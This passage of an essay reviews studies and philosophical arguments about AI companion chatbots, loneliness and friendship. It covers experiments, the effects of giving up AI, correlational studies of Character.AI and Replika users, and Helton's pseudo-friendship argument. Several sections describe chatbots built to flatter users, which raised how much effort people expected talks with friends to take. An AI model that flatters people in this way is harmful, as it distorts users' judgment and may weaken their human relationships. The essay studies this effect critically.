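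The results of the two long trials conflict on one point. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a similar measure, which included feeling connected, fell by 1.7 points a week. The trials used different models and schedules, and Kirk and colleagues' participants had about 20 conversations instead of 12, so perhaps the novelty had more time to wear off.

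A chatbot's memory had surprisingly little effect. Kirk and colleagues let some versions of a chatbot use earlier conversations, and people noticed, but this changed little else. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Some of the models used what participants had said on previous days, and others used a summary of a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. In a human friendship, one would expect people to grow closer as they get to know each other.

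### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots comfort people, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each use, and they underestimated how much it would help. The benefit came especially from feeling heard.

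People can feel relief after each conversation without any lasting improvement. The experiment with first-year students suggests this, since only texting with another student made people meaningfully less lonely. A three-week trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also suggests it. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Overall, the companion had no effect, good or bad, on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

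### Two weeks without AI

All these trials gave people a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and detected messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

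The people who abstained from AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the others, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

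Most of these people did not treat ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mainly to get things done, and a fifth had never used it socially. Zhao and colleagues think ChatGPT had taken over small requests that would otherwise have brought people together. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on coworkers. But only about 8% of those who abstained described turning to people in this way, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

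People in the experiment unavoidably know whether they have given up AI, and someone who has done so for an $80 bonus may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Asking the comparison group to abstain for a day would reduce this problem without removing it. More people also dropped out of the comparison group (26% against 14%), although the results held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

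If the effect is real, it mainly concerns what Aristotle called friendships of utility, and even the makers of a perfectly honest chatbot should worry about it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so flattery alone doesn't seem to reduce that time, but convenience might. A woman who gets good, candid advice from her phone at midnight has less reason to ask her neighbour the next morning, and the neighbour might have told her something she hadn't thought to ask about.

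### People who confide in companions

The trials mostly recruited ordinary adults, who may differ from people who choose a companion app and talk to it every night. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues studied users of AI companions in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Stanford University (2026), users who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with a companion tended to have lower well-being. The researchers found this striking because people who open up to other humans usually have higher well-being. Among people with few human contacts, intense use was also associated with low well-being, most strongly when they had come to the chatbot for company. But some intense users, who took pride in their use or found it meaningful, were doing well.

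These are correlations, and they can't support the causal claim suggested by headlines such as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Confiding in a chatbot may make people unhappy, perhaps because it has no secrets to share in return. But people with serious troubles also have more to confide, and those who feel they can't tell a friend may tell a chatbot instead. Confiding in a diary would probably show the same correlation. Zhao and colleagues say in their paper on giving up AI that observational studies can't separate AI's effects from pre-existing differences.

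Studies that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at first were more likely to be using it for companionship and confiding in it a year later, whatever their original reason for using it. Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, even after accounting for well-being at the start, and heavy users spent less time with other people in person.

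The researchers' explanation is that chatbots displace human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the data fit equally well with people losing touch with friends first, perhaps after moving to a new city, and then using chatbots more. The link through human company was also very weak, at about 0.02 of a standard deviation in well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use. 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had been lighter users and less happy at the start than those who didn't, and the researchers could only partly correct for these differences.

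Loneliness and chatbot use could also each lead to the other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* reports research suggesting that lonely people who look to chatbots for company may end up lonelier. Talayeh Aledavood and colleagues at Aalto University analysed the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users and conducted in-depth interviews. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the users found support in their companions, but their language showed increasing signs of distress. Aledavood thinks that effortless support raises "the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people gradually stop reaching out.

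That is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found in their experiments, where flattery made people expect a conversation with a friend to take more effort. Their participants had not withdrawn from anyone after three weeks. Perhaps withdrawal takes longer, or happens mainly to people who were lonely when they started. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were stronger in people with weak social ties, which is slight evidence against the second possibility.

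### Attachment and addiction

Researchers often describe users of these products as attached or addicted. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies published between 2010 and 2025 and found no proof of either. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that attachment in the psychological sense involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and being upset by separation. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other things, or carrying on despite real harm. Feeling fond of a chatbot and using it every day doesn't meet either definition.

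The review is small and is not presented as exhaustive. The records of its original search had also been lost, and every study had to be checked again. But the distinction is useful for reading the trials. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by sadness when conversations ended, which corresponds to only one of the four features and which people also feel when they finish a long novel.

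Some users may be attached or addicted even though this hasn't been proven, but friendship doesn't depend on whether they are. People can be character friends without meeting the clinical definition of attachment, and an infant who meets it is not yet anyone's character friend.

### Whether a chatbot obstructs the capacity for friendship

Helton argues that some relationships with chatbots are bad for people even if they have no bad effects at all. She calls them pseudo-friendships. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of Manitoba, or rehearses a part with it, is not in one. The term covers people who are emotionally bonded to a chatbot and try to exercise with it their capacity for friendship, which is at least a capacity to give and receive care for its own sake. Her argument goes as follows:

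1. The capacity for friendship is one of the central human capacities, like those for knowledge and for control over one's own body.
2. It is bad in itself for a person to be thwarted in exercising such a capacity.
3. Someone in a pseudo-friendship is trying to exercise the capacity for friendship and is bound to fail, because a chatbot can neither care about her nor receive her care.
4. So pseudo-friendships are bad in themselves, although their benefits may outweigh this.

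Helton supports the second step by imagining someone who keeps blocking your way along the pavement. You can still walk, and you are free to walk elsewhere, but he has thwarted you. Similarly, a person who seeks knowledge through pseudo-science is bound to fail, even if she enjoys it and uses sound methods in the rest of her life.

Aristotle's remark about counterfeit friends gives this some support. A man whose companion only pretended to love him for his character has lost something, even if he enjoyed every dinner and never found out. Helton can explain this loss without pointing to any consequence.

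Her argument works less well for users who know what they are talking to. She applies it even to people who don't believe that their chatbot cares about them but constantly feel as if it does. The philosopher Luke Roelofs objected in a comment that being thwarted is bad when it frustrates what a person is, on reflection, trying to do. If you tie your own legs together for a comedy act, your efforts to walk will fail, but nothing bad has happened to you. A lonely woman who knows that her companion can't be her friend, but talks to it as if it were one because that makes the evening easier, may be getting what she wants.

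Roelofs seems right about this woman. Helton could reply that she longs for a friend whatever she believes, and that this is sad. It may be, but it seems sad because she is lonely, which the chatbot did not cause. Helton's argument is much stronger for users who sincerely want a friend and think they have found one. It applies to them whether or not the chatbot flatters, so an honest companion would be no better in this respect. It also depends on Helton's earlier claim that chatbots have no interests of their own.

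Roelofs suspects that chatbots may degrade the capacity for friendship in a more ordinary way, by letting people's friendship skills weaken from disuse. Helton thinks this may also be true, but she is arguing something else. Unlike her claim, Roelofs's can be tested, but there is little evidence so far. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that flattery changes what people expect of a conversation with a friend, and Zhao and colleagues showed that people see more of each other without AI. Neither team tested whether anyone had become worse at being a friend.

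### Practice for human friendship

Some hope that chatbots will instead make people better at friendship. Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota article, says that they help some people get better at talking with their human friends. Helton does not object to this, since a shy person who practises on a chatbot is not trying to befriend it.

The long trials give this hope little support. Three weeks of flattering conversation didn't make people feel better understood by other humans, and a month with a warm chatbot didn't improve users' social connections. In the trial with word games, people who saw the companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with others, but they were judging the effects themselves. None of these trials were designed to teach users anything, though, and talking about one's own problems every day doesn't give practice in listening to someone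 else's.

Aristotle says in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, depending on how they practise. A flattering chatbot is a bad partner for somebody learning to get on with people, because it never misunderstands a clumsy remark, takes offence at a cruel one, or needs the conversation to be about itself. A user could become fluent in talking about himself without finding his friends any better company.

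A chatbot that played a difficult friend might teach more. The man who missed the wedding could rehearse his apology with one that interrupted him, brought up the last time he had let his sister down, and did not forgive him straight away. He would probably do better when he phoned her, as people do in job interviews after practising, but researchers would have to ask her to find out.
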